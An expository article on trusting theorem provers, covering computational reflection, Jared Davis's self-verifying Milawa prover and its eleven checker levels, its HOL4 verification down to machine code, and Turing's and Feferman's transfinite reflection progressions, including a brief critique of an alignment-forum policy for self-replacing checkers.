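Davis and Schwartz expected large savings but had no theorem proving this. They measured the difficulty of a statement by the length of the shortest input that makes the verifier accept it, and noted that a rule for algebra reduces the difficulty of an algebraic identity to 1. Harrison objected that this measure counts inferences and ignores the computation each one takes. To get real speed, the rule must also run as an ordinary program. Davis and Schwartz saw that this requires a proof that the program is correct, based on a formula describing how the computer works. They allowed that the formula might be an axiom about a physical machine.

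Boyer and Moore (1979), in *Metafunctions*, implemented a simpler version of the idea in a working prover, letting users add code that rewrites expressions. They introduced a function MEANING instead of coding the logic's rules of inference inside the logic. MEANING takes a coded expression and values for its variables, and returns the expression's value. The prover accepts a user's function f if it can prove that f(X) always codes an expression with the same meaning as the one X codes. This theorem is about values, not proofs, so it needs no reflection rule. MEANING avoids the problem of defining truth because it covers only functions defined before it, not itself.

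Their main example, CANCEL, removes terms that occur on both sides of an equation, however deeply nested they are. It turns b + (c + (i + x)) = (a + (i + j)) + (k + x) into b + c = a + (j + k). The prover already had the rule that x + y = x + z is equivalent to y = z, but could apply it only when the common term came first on both sides. The first attempt to prove CANCEL correct exposed a bug. If a term occurred twice on one side and once on the other, CANCEL removed all three occurrences. Fixing this and completing the proof took one of them less than a day.

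After the proof, the prover ran compiled code for CANCEL, about as fast as code written by hand. It used the same data structure for an expression and for its code, so translating between them took no time. Harrison calls the step from the mathematical function to the compiled one careful but informal. For example, the underlying Lisp system silently returned wrong results when integers grew too large, so Boyer and Moore wrote a special addition function. Even so, their requirements were much stricter than those of the earlier prover FOL, whose users could attach any code to a symbol and, Harrison remarks, could have made 1 + 1 evaluate to 1.

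Proof by computation is now an ordinary technique in Rocq, where programs that find proofs are called tactics. *Library Cpdt.Reflection*, a textbook chapter, explains how to build reflective tactics. A reflective tactic translates the goal into a data structure and applies the correctness theorem of a verified procedure, which the kernel then runs. The translating program doesn't need to be correct, because the kernel checks that the data structure denotes the original goal. Rocq's standard tactics for equations in rings and fields work this way.

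### Harrison's case for a fixed kernel

Harrison's survey argued that provers could mostly do without reflection, because an LCF system already lets users add proof procedures without proving them correct. Harrison found no support in theory or case studies for critics' complaint that the LCF design is hopelessly slow because every inference must go through the kernel.

Many slow procedures spend their time searching. A resolution prover may examine millions of formulas before it finds a short refutation, but the kernel only has to check the refutation. Factorising a polynomial is likewise harder than checking the answer by multiplying the factors. A rich logic also lets users prove a general theorem once and apply it many times, which achieves much of what reflection offers. And people using an interactive prover spend more time thinking than waiting for it to run.

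Harrison tested the argument on binary decision diagrams as a deliberately hard case. They are a way of storing propositional formulas that depends on shared data structures and gives no answer that is quick to check. The version that went through the kernel was about 40 times slower than a direct implementation. Harrison also conceded that arithmetic could be much slower, since a prover needs many inferences to add two numbers, which a processor does in one instruction.

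Reflection also has drawbacks that its advocates had tended to neglect. It saves time only if the verified procedure runs as real code, and the fastest procedures often use arrays and other modifiable memory, which are hard to reason about. Reflection does not readily produce a low-level proof that an independent checker could verify. By 1995, only one major prover had used reflection, and its users rarely did.

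Later measurements partly support Harrison. In *Verifying and reflecting quantifier elimination for Presburger arithmetic*, Chaieb and Nipkow verified a decision procedure for statements about integers with addition but no general multiplication. When run as code, the procedure was 200 times faster than an LCF-style version and as fast as an unverified program written by hand. In a later article, they implemented procedures for integer and real arithmetic in Isabelle, both by reflection and in LCF style, and found reflection between 10 and 100 times faster. These results are compatible with Harrison's expectation that the LCF approach would be slower by constant factors that would seldom make a feasible proof infeasible. But a factor of 200 reduces half an hour to nine seconds, which matters to anyone waiting for a proof.

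The argument is weaker for systems that store complete proofs. Harrison was mainly defending HOL, which discards each inference, and admitted that inferences take more resources in Nuprl, which keeps them, as Rocq does. In the evenness example, the stored proof grows with the square of the number, while the reflective one grows in proportion to it, so the difference is more than a constant factor. Large verification projects have also had problems with slow proofs. Dodds (2015) describes tactics for verifying C programs in Rocq as very slow and uses computational reflection to build an efficient replacement.

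Rocq's researchers also found a way around the difficulty with arrays. Armand, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Extending Coq with Imperative Features and its Application to SAT Verification*, added imperative features to the system's evaluator, so that verified programs could handle heavier computations. One use was checking the output of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a propositional formula can be true. Besson, in *Itauto*, used native machine integers to speed up a reflective tactic for logic. These features make the trusted base larger. Coq's *Primitive objects*, a page of the system's manual, states that the declarations for arrays are axioms that users must trust. (Lean's compiled evaluation has a similar cost.)

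Harrison's concern about independent checking has a partial answer. In Rocq, the correctness theorem for an evenness test is a function that builds proofs. The tutorial *computational reflection primer* runs this function on 2,048 and recovers the long proof that applies the same rules repeatedly. An independent checker could be given this ordinary proof, but it would then have to process the large proof that reflection was meant to avoid. To keep the saving, the checker needs its own evaluator.

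Harrison's advice holds up when a system discards its proofs or spends most of its time on search. But reflection is worth the extra trusted code when a system keeps long proofs that come mostly from routine calculation.

### A policy for repeated replacement

A proposal on an online forum for AI alignment research applies the same idea to a checker that updates itself. If the current checker proves that a candidate accepts only what the current checker accepts, the candidate receives all of the current checker's rights, including the right to approve successors by the same test. The proposal responds to Löb's theorem, which prevents a checker from proving even an exact copy of itself sound. A copy easily passes the new test, so the chain of successors can continue indefinitely without loss of strength.

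Under this policy, later checkers can be faster, use better notation and run code suited to new hardware. Assuming only that the first checker is 1-consistent, no later generation can prove new theorems. The policy essentially applies Davis and Schwartz's justifying sentence to whole checkers instead of single rules, and their argument carries over.

Only inconsistent theories prove every statement, so the forum post is wrong to dismiss the case of an unsound first checker on the ground that such a checker can prove anything anyway. PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is again an example. If PA is consistent, this theory is unsound but doesn't prove 0 = 1. It does prove that it proves every statement, so it would approve any candidate, including one that accepts 0 = 1.

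The policy also rejects some harmless candidates. The post describes one that checks proofs normally unless a certain program halts, in which case it accepts everything. If the program never halts but the current checker can't prove it, the candidate fails the test.

If A is 1-consistent, it also cannot approve a checker that follows Parikh's rule and accepts s whenever someone supplies an A-proof of Prov(s). A would have to prove "if Prov(Prov(s)), then Prov(s)" for every s, which Löb's theorem rules out. But the policy can still get the benefit of the rule one statement at a time. For example, once A has proved Prov(Φ) for Solovay's sentence Φ, it can approve a checker that accepts only Φ.

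## Milawa, a prover that replaced its own checker

Milawa is a working prover that starts with a checker too primitive for practical use and replaces it ten times. Before each replacement, it must prove that the new checker accepts only statements the first one could accept. Jared Davis built it for the thesis *A self-verifying theorem prover*, completed at the University of Texas at Austin in 2009.

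Davis modeled Milawa on ACL2, a powerful prover often used to verify hardware. ACL2 has no small kernel, and the thesis lists about 40 reasoning errors that ACL2's developers fixed between 1998 and 2009. An LCF-style system sends every inference through a kernel. Davis wanted to avoid this by establishing in advance that a prover like ACL2 can be trusted.

### The logic and the first checker

Milawa's logic describes natural numbers, symbols (names such as "nil") and ordered pairs, from which users build lists. It has twelve primitive functions, such as those for adding numbers or taking pairs apart, and 52 axioms about them. Formulas are built from equations using "not" and "or". Users can define recursive functions if they prove that the recursion always ends. Without this condition, someone could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), which contradicts the theorem that nothing equals one more than itself.

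Functions in the logic also run as programs in Lisp, a programming language whose main data structure is the list. Formulas and proofs are lists too, so the proof checker can be described directly in the logic it checks, without Gödel's encoding into prime powers.

A proof is a tree of steps. Each step gives its conclusion, the rule it uses and the subproofs it depends on. The first checker, called Level 1, goes through the tree and compares each step with the rule it names. The rules are very small. One of them, cut, leads from "A or B" and "not A, or C" to "B or C". Merely exchanging the two sides of an "or" takes two further steps:

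1. A or B (given)
2. not A, or A (an instance of a basic rule)
3. B or A (cut, from 1 and 2)

Level 1 occupies the first 800 lines of Milawa's kernel. The rest is mostly a loop that processes commands to define a function, prove a theorem or switch to a new checker.

### What the switch command requires

To install a new checker, the user first defines it as a function in the logic. It takes the same four inputs as Level 1: an alleged proof, a list of axioms, a list of theorems already proved, and a table showing how many arguments each function takes. The user must then prove a formula that Davis calls the fidelity claim:

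For every x and every choice of the other three inputs, if the new checker accepts x, then Level 1, given those same three inputs, accepts some p with the same conclusion as x.

When the user gives the switch command, the kernel constructs this formula from the new checker's name and looks for it among the theorems it has accepted. If the formula is missing, the kernel stops with an error. Otherwise the new checker examines all later proofs, including the one needed for the next switch. Level 1 therefore checks the proof about Level 2, and Level 2 checks the proof about Level 3. The formula always compares the new checker with Level 1, even after several switches. Because it covers every list of axioms and theorems, it still applies after the user adds more definitions.

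The logic cannot directly express "there is a p", so Davis used a function whose value is, by axiom, a proof of the given formula whenever one exists. The axiom provides no method for finding that proof, so the Lisp version of the function stops with an error.

The fidelity claim is about a function in the logic, but the kernel runs a Lisp program. If the two differed, the theorem would not apply to the program. The kernel therefore creates both from the same definition and blocks any later attempt to redefine the program.

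After a switch, the kernel records as a theorem whatever the new checker accepts, even though no Level 1 proof of it has been written out. This uses the reflection rule, so it is safe only if the logic is 1-consistent. The thesis supports that assumption with an ordinary mathematical argument that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth.

### Why a single proof was too large

For each technique in the prover, Davis wrote a second, slower version that also produces a Level 1 proof of its result. For example, when the prover computes that the factorial of 5 is 120, the slower version constructs a proof of that equation from primitive steps. Davis then proved that, for all suitable inputs, the slower version produces a proof that Level 1 accepts and that has the right conclusion. Users can therefore trust the fast version without running the slow one.

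Davis first worked out the whole argument in ACL2, using about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas. This version was only a plan, and Milawa's guarantee doesn't depend on ACL2. Davis then repeated the argument in Milawa, almost lemma for lemma, and used the slower versions to write out the proofs for checking. The thesis compares trusting a prover to check itself to asking someone whether they ever lie. In Milawa, the prover found the proofs of its own reliability, but a much simpler program checked them.

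A single Level 1 proof that the finished prover is faithful would have been far too large for the available computers. One routine regrouping inside a four-part "or" takes 126 primitive steps, and the prover's larger procedures use such manipulations constantly. Davis measured proofs by the number of ordered pairs they contain, counting a repeated part each time it occurs, even if the computer stores it only once. The Level 1 proof of just one lemma about evaluating expressions had passed 25 billion pairs when a server with 32 GB of memory ran out of space.

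The same lemma had a smaller proof at higher levels and took less time to check. Its Level 2 proof had 8.3 billion pairs and took almost nine hours to check. At Level 7, where Davis actually proved it, the proof had 222 million pairs and took 31 minutes, and at Level 11 it had 27 million pairs and took under three minutes. For another lemma, which was small enough to prove at every level, the proof shrank from 3.7 billion pairs at Level 1 to 0.8 million at Level 11, and the checking time fell from more than three hours to 13 seconds.

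This series of levels works because each one has to justify only a modest addition. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, so the proof of its fidelity is short enough for Level 1 to check. Those rules shorten later proofs that use them, which makes the proof for Level 3 short enough for Level 2 to check. To decide what to add next, Davis measured which parts of the prover contributed most to proof size. He aimed to keep each proof below 500 million pairs, though some exceeded that.

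### The eleven levels

The table below uses figures from *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Each row covers the proofs needed to install that level, and the level below checked those proofs. The times are from a MacBook with 4 GB of memory. About 90% of the theorems in the Level 2 row come from basic libraries about arithmetic, lists and the logic itself.

| Level | What it newly accepts as one step | Theorems | Size (billion pairs) | Checking time (minutes) |
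|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple rules for "or" and "not", such as exchanging two sides | 4,188 | 18.5 | 98 |
| 3 | Longer propositional rules; rules for equality and "if" | 815 | 8.0 | 104 |
| 4 | Assorted rules that support case splitting and rewriting | 991 | 19.1 | 173 |
| 5 | Chains of equalities drawn from assumptions; replacing parts of a goal | 1,071 | 9.3 | 174 |
| 6 | The core of the case-splitting procedure | 402 | 3.3 | 68 |
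| 7 | A complete case split | 749 | 0.9 | 31 |
| 8 | Rewriting, with a record of what the rewriter did | 1,059 | 6.8 | 208 |
| 9 | Rewriting a whole goal with unconditional rules, without a record | 2,475 | 1.5 | 81 |
| 10 | The same with conditional rules | 616 | 60.6 | 121 |
| 11 | Any sequence of the prover's tactics, including induction | 1,169 | 2.7 | 83 |

Levels 2 to 4 mostly add fixed patterns of inference, each replacing a short derivation. The next three levels build up to case splitting, which turns a goal containing "if a then b else c" into two goals, one assuming a and the other assuming its negation. Level 6 was particularly difficult. Davis's early attempts at its main proof came to more than 10 billion pairs, and one reached 78 billion, because the same distinction between cases reappeared at every stage. Hiding that distinction inside a new function cut the proof to 759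 million pairs.

Milawa's main method is rewriting, which uses earlier theorems as rules for replacing terms with equal ones. At Level 8, the rewriter records its work, and the checker checks that record line by line. At Level 9, the checker instead runs the rewriter and compares the result with the one in the proof. Level 10 does the same for rules with conditions, such as an equation that holds only when x is a number. The rewriter must establish the condition before it applies such a rule.

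Level 10 also has the largest single proof on the ladder, with 19.6 billion pairs, down from 241 billion in an earlier version. The current proof is so repetitive that it fits in a 110 MB file. The proofs for Level 10 took less time to check than the much smaller ones for Level 8 because Davis changed the Level 8 checker to skip assumptions it had just checked.

A typical Level 11 proof consists of one step that sets out the prover's whole plan, plus a wrapper that lists the rules it uses. On the project's web page, Davis says this last checker is really a theorem prover.

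A more powerful checker isn't necessarily faster. The first version of Level 9 spent more than five minutes validating its library of rules before it started checking a proof. Sorting the lists before comparing them reduced this to about two seconds.

The complete set of proofs filled 8.4 GB. To guard against hardware and software faults, Davis tried to check it on 18 combinations of four computers and several Lisp systems. Eleven combinations finished, in times from 19 hours to 13 days, and none rejected a proof. The other seven crashed or ran out of memory. One of these was a home-built computer running Clozure Common Lisp. According to the defence slides for *A self-verifying theorem prover*, from three months earlier, the same combination had checked all the proofs in 13.8 hours.

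### From the logic to the machine code

The ladder reduces trust in Level 11 to trust in the logic, the kernel and the Lisp system that runs the kernel. An error in any of these could undermine every level, since a kernel that accepted one false fidelity claim could install a checker that accepts anything. Magnus Myreen and Davis therefore verified all three in HOL4, an LCF-style prover for higher-order logic. They published the result in a conference paper in 2014 and a longer article in 2015.

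Davis and Myreen began with the logic. They defined in HOL4 what it means for a Milawa formula to be true, and proved that the logic's 13 rules derive only true formulas. The hardest rule to prove sound was induction, which in Milawa can use an ordering that extends far beyond the natural numbers. Induction is sound only if no sequence can descend through that ordering forever, and HOL4 users had already proved that none can.

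Milawa also requires a proof that each recursive function terminates. Suppose f(n, k) = k when n is 0, and otherwise f(n, k) = f(n − 1, f(n − 1, k + 1)). Because one call to f appears inside another, the condition for termination mentions f before f has a definition. Milawa therefore checks the termination proof in an intermediate state, where the name f is allowed but its equation is not yet available. Davis and Myreen reproduced this state in HOL4 and proved that a function satisfying the definition always exists.

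To verify the kernel, they started from its source code. A tool translated each Lisp function into a HOL4 function and proved that the two compute the same results. They then showed that every command preserves two properties: all recorded theorems follow from the logic's rules, and the current checker accepts only statements that do. Because the logic is sound, any fidelity claim that Milawa has proved is true, which means the required Level 1 proofs exist. The switch command therefore preserves the second property. This machine-checked proof replaces the thesis's informal argument and covers any checker that a user might install, not just Davis's ten.

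The conference paper by Davis and Myreen gives the kernel's size as about 2,000 lines of Lisp, while the 2015 article gives it as 1,700. The difference is probably due to another 300 unverified lines that the article mentions, which are needed only when the kernel runs on an ordinary Common Lisp system.

Ordinary Lisp systems are too large to verify, so Myreen and Davis wrote Jitawa, a Lisp system of 8,200 machine instructions, and proved it correct against a model of part of the x86 instruction set. Jitawa compiles each function as the user defines it, so new checkers run as machine code. It also had to read the whole ladder as one 4 GB file containing 525 million abbreviations. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on Clozure Common Lisp.

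The final theorem combines these results. If Jitawa starts with enough memory and receives Milawa's kernel followed by any input on which the run ends, either it stops with an error message or every formula it prints as a theorem is true. The proof uncovered no soundness bugs in Milawa, but it revealed two minor mistakes. One allowed malformed parameter lists and might have caused unpredictable behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system.

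The proof still assumes that the processor behaves like the model and that the operating system does not interfere. Nobody has verified the short C and assembly program that allocates memory and starts Jitawa, or the routines that read input and write output. We also have to trust HOL4 and the definitions of "true" and "prints" written in it. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that a complete Lisp system is correct, but HOL4 runs on a large unverified implementation of another language, ML.

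Given those assumptions, Level 11 is as trustworthy as Level 1, but its theory is no stronger, since switching checkers adds no axioms. By Gödel's theorem, even Level 11 cannot prove that Milawa's logic is consistent. HOL4 can prove this because higher-order logic is considerably stronger.

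## Accepting a stronger theory by repeated reflection

Milawa's ladder makes proofs shorter but adds no theorems. To prove more, a verifier needs new axioms. The natural candidates are the statements that its theory is consistent and that whatever the theory proves is true, which Gödel's and Löb's theorems show the verifier cannot prove. People who rely on the verifier usually believe these statements already. Adding either one gives a stronger theory that cannot prove the corresponding statement about itself, so the process can continue, even past infinitely many steps. Each step looks as safe as the one before, but the way the steps are counted can make the process unsafe.

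### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

Logicians usually add one of the following to a theory T. Prov(s) again means that T has a proof of s.

- Consistency, or Con(T): Prov(0 = 1) is false.
- Local reflection: if Prov(s), then s. This is one axiom for each sentence s.
- Uniform reflection: for every number n, if Prov(P(n)), then P(n). This is one axiom for each property P that the language can express.

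Uniform reflection implies local reflection, because P may be a sentence that doesn't mention n. Local reflection implies consistency, because T refutes 0 = 1. For Peano arithmetic (PA), uniform reflection is strictly stronger than local reflection, which is strictly stronger than consistency.

Con(PA) implies that all of PA's universal theorems are true. A universal statement has the form "every number has property P", where a program can check whether a given number has P.

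Local reflection also proves that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, which PA + Con(PA) cannot prove about itself. By the reflection axiom for the sentence "PA is inconsistent", if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. But local reflection implies that PA is consistent, so PA does not prove its own inconsistency. Adding Con(PA) to PA therefore causes no contradiction.

Uniform reflection, in turn, proves that PA with local reflection is consistent. Each local reflection axiom follows from PA and at most one true universal statement, which Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018) prove in a more general form in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability*. If PA proves a sentence s, the axiom for s follows immediately. If it doesn't, "no number codes a proof of s" is a true universal statement, and the axiom follows because its "if" part is false. So if local reflection led to a contradiction,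 PA would refute some true universal statement. Uniform reflection rules this out for all universal statements together, while local reflection can only do so for one at a time.

The Paris–Harrington principle is a natural statement that has only a selector proof in PA but becomes provable with uniform reflection. PA proves "for every n, PA proves case n", and uniform reflection turns this into "for every n, case n holds". Grobner therefore places selector proofs just below uniform reflection in strength.

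The same move produces induction. Elementary arithmetic is a weak theory with induction only for simple, checkable properties. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2019), in *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth*, explain what happens when we add uniform reflection to it:

1. Take any property P and any number n. Elementary arithmetic proves "if P(0), and P passes from each number up to n to the next, then P(n)", by applying the second condition n times.
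2. It also proves that such a proof exists for every n.
3. Uniform reflection then gives the statement for all n together, which is induction for P.

Kreisel and Lévy showed that the resulting theory is exactly PA. Anyone who accepts PA has therefore accepted one round of uniform reflection over a weaker theory.

### Stages beyond the finite ones

In 1939 Alan Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, described how to repeat such additions without end. If we add consistency each time, the progression looks like this:

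- Stage 0 is T.
- Stage α + 1 is stage α plus the statement that stage α is consistent.
- A limit stage has infinitely many stages before it, with no last one, and contains everything in them.

The first limit stage is ω (omega), which comes after all the finite stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. It contains infinitely many consistency statements but does not prove its own consistency, so stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent.

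This definition is incomplete, as *On the hierarchy of natural theories* points out. The statement that stage ω is consistent must be a sentence of arithmetic, so it must contain a formula that describes the infinitely many axioms of stage ω. Many formulas describe the same axioms, and the definition does not specify which one to use, so it does not determine stage ω + 1.

To make it precise, we first fix a program that compares any two positions. The diagonal lemma then supplies a formula Ax(a, y), read as "y is an axiom of stage a", that holds exactly when one of these conditions does:

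- y is an axiom of T.
- For some position b before a, y is the sentence "the theory whose axioms satisfy Ax(b, …) is consistent".

The formula uses its own code to construct the sentences about earlier stages. For local or uniform reflection, the second condition mentions reflection axioms instead.

For a given ordering of positions, any two progressions that meet this description are provably equivalent. The proof uses reflexive induction. To establish a claim for all positions, it is enough for T to prove that, for every a, if T proves the claim for all positions before a, then the claim holds at a. Freund justifies this principle as follows. Suppose T proves the general claim. Then T proves the claim for the positions before any a, so the claim holds at a, and hence everywhere. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if the general claim is provable in T, then it is true. By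 Löb's theorem, T proves the general claim. Löb's theorem is thus a main tool for reasoning about stronger verifiers, although it also stops a verifier from proving itself sound.

*Dependent choice and iterated beta_n-model reflection* (2026) studies reflection principles for theories about sets of numbers. It proves that a self-referential definition by Pakhomov and Walsh is equivalent to a separately formulated one, so the self-reference is not essential to the idea.

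### Ordinals and their notations

The positions in a progression are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2, …, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω·2. Later ordinals include ω·3, ω², ω^ω, and ε₀ (epsilon-zero), which is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The ordinals are well-ordered, which means they contain no infinite descending sequence.

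A progression needs to be well-ordered to be safe. Suppose T is sound but some later stage is not. In a well-ordered progression, there must be a first unsound stage. That stage adds to T only axioms for the consistency or soundness of earlier stages. Since the earlier stages are sound, these axioms are true and the stage is sound too, contradicting the assumption. If the ordering has an infinite descending sequence, there may be no first unsound stage, and the argument fails.

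A verifier can't store an infinite ordering, but it can store a program that compares positions. For ω + 1, such a program could order the natural numbers as usual except that 0 comes last: 1, 2, 3, …, 0. The logician Stephen Kleene devised a system, called O, in which single numbers serve as notations:

- The number 1 denotes 0.
- If a denotes α, then 2^a denotes α + 1.
- If program number e, given the inputs 0, 1, 2, …, returns notations for ever later positions, each building on the one before, then 3 × 5^e denotes the limit of those positions.

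The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 16 therefore denote 0, 1, 2 and 3. *Wider systems for linear logic with fixed points* (2026) notes that the use of 2, 3 and 5 is arbitrary. Each finite position has only one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because infinitely many programs list the finite positions.

No program can decide which numbers are genuine notations. For 3 × 5^e, one must know that program e answers on every input and that every answer is a notation of the right kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives an example of what can go wrong. Programs can refer to their own numbers, so some program e returns, on input 0, the number for the position just after a = 3 × 5^e. Stage a contains everything in the stages that e lists. One of these is the stage after a, which contains the statement that stage a is consistent. So stage a proves its own consistency,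 and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

### Turing's theorem

Turing proved that for every true universal statement there is a notation for ω + 1 at which the progression over PA proves the statement, even if each step adds only consistency. This seems to escape incompleteness, at least for universal statements.

Turing's own example was Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ with n greater than 2. The self-referring program above needs only a small change. On input k, program e does the following:

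1. It looks for a counterexample to Fermat's theorem among the numbers up to k.
2. If there is none, it returns the notation for k.
3. If there is one, it returns the number for the position just after 3 × 5^e.

Since Fermat's theorem is true, the program lists the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 3 × 5^e denotes ω. The next stage, ω + 1, has the axiom that stage 3 × 5^e is consistent. It can prove Fermat's theorem like this:

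1. Suppose there is a counterexample.
2. Then program e eventually returns the number for the position after 3 × 5^e, so stage 3 × 5^e contains the statement of its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, stage 3 × 5^e is inconsistent.
4. This contradicts the axiom, so there is no counterexample.

The proof uses no facts about exponents and none of the consistency statements from the finite stages. If Fermat's theorem had a counterexample, the same four lines would still be a correct proof from the axioms of that stage, but the stage would be inconsistent and 3 × 5^e would not denote anything. To believe the conclusion, we must know that 3 × 5^e is a notation for ω, which it is only if Fermat's theorem is true.

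Turing recognised the problem. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* quotes him as writing, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value". He had also considered ranking theorems by depth, which is how far the progression must go to prove them. If any notation is allowed, every true universal statement has depth at most ω + 1.

### Feferman's theorem

Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every true non-universal statement of arithmetic at some notation. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. The conjecture fails because, as noted earlier, each local reflection axiom follows from the theory it is about and at most one true universal statement. Applying this to each stage in order shows that every theorem of every genuine stage follows from PA and true universal statements. Arithmetic can define the set of sentences that follow in this way but not the set of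 all true sentences, so the two sets differ, and repeated local reflection leaves some true sentences unproved.

Feferman's *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* also proves that, for every true sentence of arithmetic, there is a notation at which the progression over PA based on uniform reflection proves that sentence. The original proof is very intricate. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a much shorter one in three steps. The sentence "for every x there is a prime greater than x", which PA can already prove, is enough to illustrate them.

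The first step turns the sentence, here "there is a prime above every number x", into an ordering that is well-ordered exactly when the sentence is true. For each x, we search x + 1, x + 2, … for a prime, and list x and the failed candidates in reverse order. For x = 7 the list is 10, 9, 8, 7, because 11 is prime. We put the lists for x = 0, 1, 2, … one after another. A program can compare any two entries, and PA can prove that they form an ordering without proving that every search succeeds. If every search does succeed, every list is finite and the whole ordering has length ω. If there were a last prime, its list would descend forever. More complex sentences require a tree of attempts to construct a counterexample, ordered so that an endless attempt becomes an endless descent.

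The second step proves the sentence by transfinite induction along this ordering. By transfinite induction, a property holds at every position if it holds at each position whenever it holds at all earlier ones. Here the property is "there is a prime greater than this entry". If the next candidate is prime, the property holds. If not, the next candidate is itself an entry earlier in the ordering, so by the induction hypothesis some prime is greater than it, and that prime is also greater than the current entry.

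The third step shows that uniform reflection, repeated along an ordering with one position added at the end, proves transfinite induction along that ordering. Suppose stage b proves, for each earlier position c, that induction works up to c. Uniform reflection for stage b combines these results into the statement that induction works up to every c before b, and therefore up to b. Reflexive induction justifies this assumption. The progression therefore proves transfinite induction, and with it the original sentence.

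Reflexive induction does not require a well-ordering, so the third step also works for orderings that are not well-ordered. Even for a false sentence, the construction gives a progression that proves it. As with Turing's theorem, only the claim that the ordering is a well-ordering separates the true sentences from the false ones.

Pakhomov and colleagues also determined how many stages are necessary. A sentence has complexity n if it begins with n alternating groups of "for all" and "there is", starting with "for all", followed by a checkable property. Universal statements have complexity 1, and the sentence about primes has complexity 2. For every true sentence of complexity 2n + 1, some computable ordering of length ω^n + 1 is enough. But for each n there is a true sentence of complexity 2n for which no ordering of length ω^n or less is enough.

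Notations in Kleene's system carry more information than a bare ordering, such as which position comes next, so it is harder to hide an answer in them. The bound for these notations is ω^(n+1) + 1, which for universal statements is Turing's ω + 1. Every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some notation below ω^ω, and no smaller ordinal is enough for all of them. Feferman's original bound was ω^(ω^(ω+1)). An article claimed a similar improvement in 1968, but Steven Savitt found a mistake in the proof the next year.

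A different choice of notations can make the progression much weaker. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that the progression can pass through every ordinal that has a notation and still fail to prove some true universal statements, according to *Consistency of formal systems*, a 2003 posting to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Other choices of notations let the progression prove every true sentence of arithmetic, but identifying such a choice is harder than identifying the true sentences.

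### What a verifier would have to check

A verifier could have a command that takes a notation and moves to the corresponding stage. If the first theory is sound, so is every stage with a genuine notation, so users have to judge whether the notation is genuine rather than judge each new axiom. Even a modest-sounding request to move to stage ω + 1 needs this scrutiny, because Turing's construction can hide any universal statement in it, true or false.

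The first theory also matters, because a chain of reflection principles can exist without containing any sound theory. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, present a computable infinite sequence of theories, adapted from Albert Visser, in which each theory proves every uniform reflection axiom for the next. All the theories are consistent but not 1-consistent, so each proves that a number with a certain property exists when none does.

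Stronger requirements rule out computable chains of this kind. A theory is 2-consistent if adding any true sentence of complexity 2 causes no contradiction. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh later found that whether a non-computable chain can exist depends on how a formula describes its theories. Such chains exist just beyond the computable ones if the formula describes each theory axiom by axiom. If the formula instead gives the number of a program that lists the axioms, a chain needs a more complex formula.

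The simplest protection against bad notations is to allow only one standard system. For ordinals below ε₀, for example, the notations can be expressions such as ω^ω + ω·3 + 2, and a short, familiar program can compare them. Mathematicians have independent reasons to believe that this ordering is a well-ordering, and nobody can encode Fermat's theorem in it.

But no one has found a precise definition of a "natural" system that would let a verifier recognise one. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* cites results showing that an ordering's length does not determine whether induction along it proves a theory consistent. For any reasonable theory, Kreisel constructed an ordering of length only ω along which induction proves the theory consistent. Conversely, Lev Beklemishev showed that for any reasonable theory, every computable ordinal has a contrived ordering along which induction does not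 prove the theory consistent. A person therefore has to read the program that defines the ordering, just as they have to read the definitions in a theorem's statement.

### Proving each ordering before using it

Another protection is to let the verifier move to a new stage only after an already accepted stage proves that the new ordering is well-ordered. Logicians call this an autonomous progression. It blocks Turing's trick, because the verifier would have to prove that program e lists genuine notations, and so prove Fermat's theorem, before it could use the stage that proves Fermat's theorem.

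PA can't express that an ordering is well-ordered, because this is a claim about all sets of numbers. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte therefore used ramified analysis, a series of theories that sort sets of numbers into levels. A set's definition may refer only to sets from lower levels, a restriction known as predicativity. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) gives the rule for autonomous progressions. Zero is a predicative ordinal. If α is predicative and the theory for α proves that a computable ordering is well-ordered, then the length of that ordering is predicative too. Feferman and Schütte proved that this process reaches every ordinal below Γ₀ (gamma-zero), but not Γ₀ itself.

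The ordinal Γ₀ can be described using functions that list ordinals in increasing order. The first, φ₁, lists the ordinals α for which ω^α = α, the smallest of which is φ₁(0) = ε₀. Then φ₂ lists the ordinals α for which φ₁(α) = α, φ₃ does the same for φ₂, and so on through infinite indices. Starting with ε₀ and repeatedly replacing α with φ_α(0) gives an increasing sequence whose limit is Γ₀.

The theory ATR₀ also has strength exactly Γ₀ and, over a weak base theory, is equivalent to several well-known theorems of ordinary mathematics. *Inverting ω-model reflection* (2026) proves that ATR₀ is equivalent to a single reflection principle for a weaker theory. Under this principle, every set of numbers belongs to a model that satisfies the weaker theory and has only the ordinary numbers as its numbers.

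Nick Weaver disputes that Γ₀ is the limit of predicative reasoning. *Predicative well-ordering* (2018) asks why someone who can see that the process reaches every ordinal in the sequence above can't conclude that Γ₀ is also well-ordered. An earlier paper, *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, describes this inference as a single act of reflection on the whole process.

*Is set theory indispensable?* (2009) raises a more technical objection. When a stage proves that an ordering is well-ordered, it proves only that induction works for membership in a set, which is not enough to justify trusting the theory at the new position. The limit is exactly Γ₀ only if a predicative reasoner can infer A from "a is a genuine notation, and stage a proves A" in every particular case without accepting that this inference is always correct.

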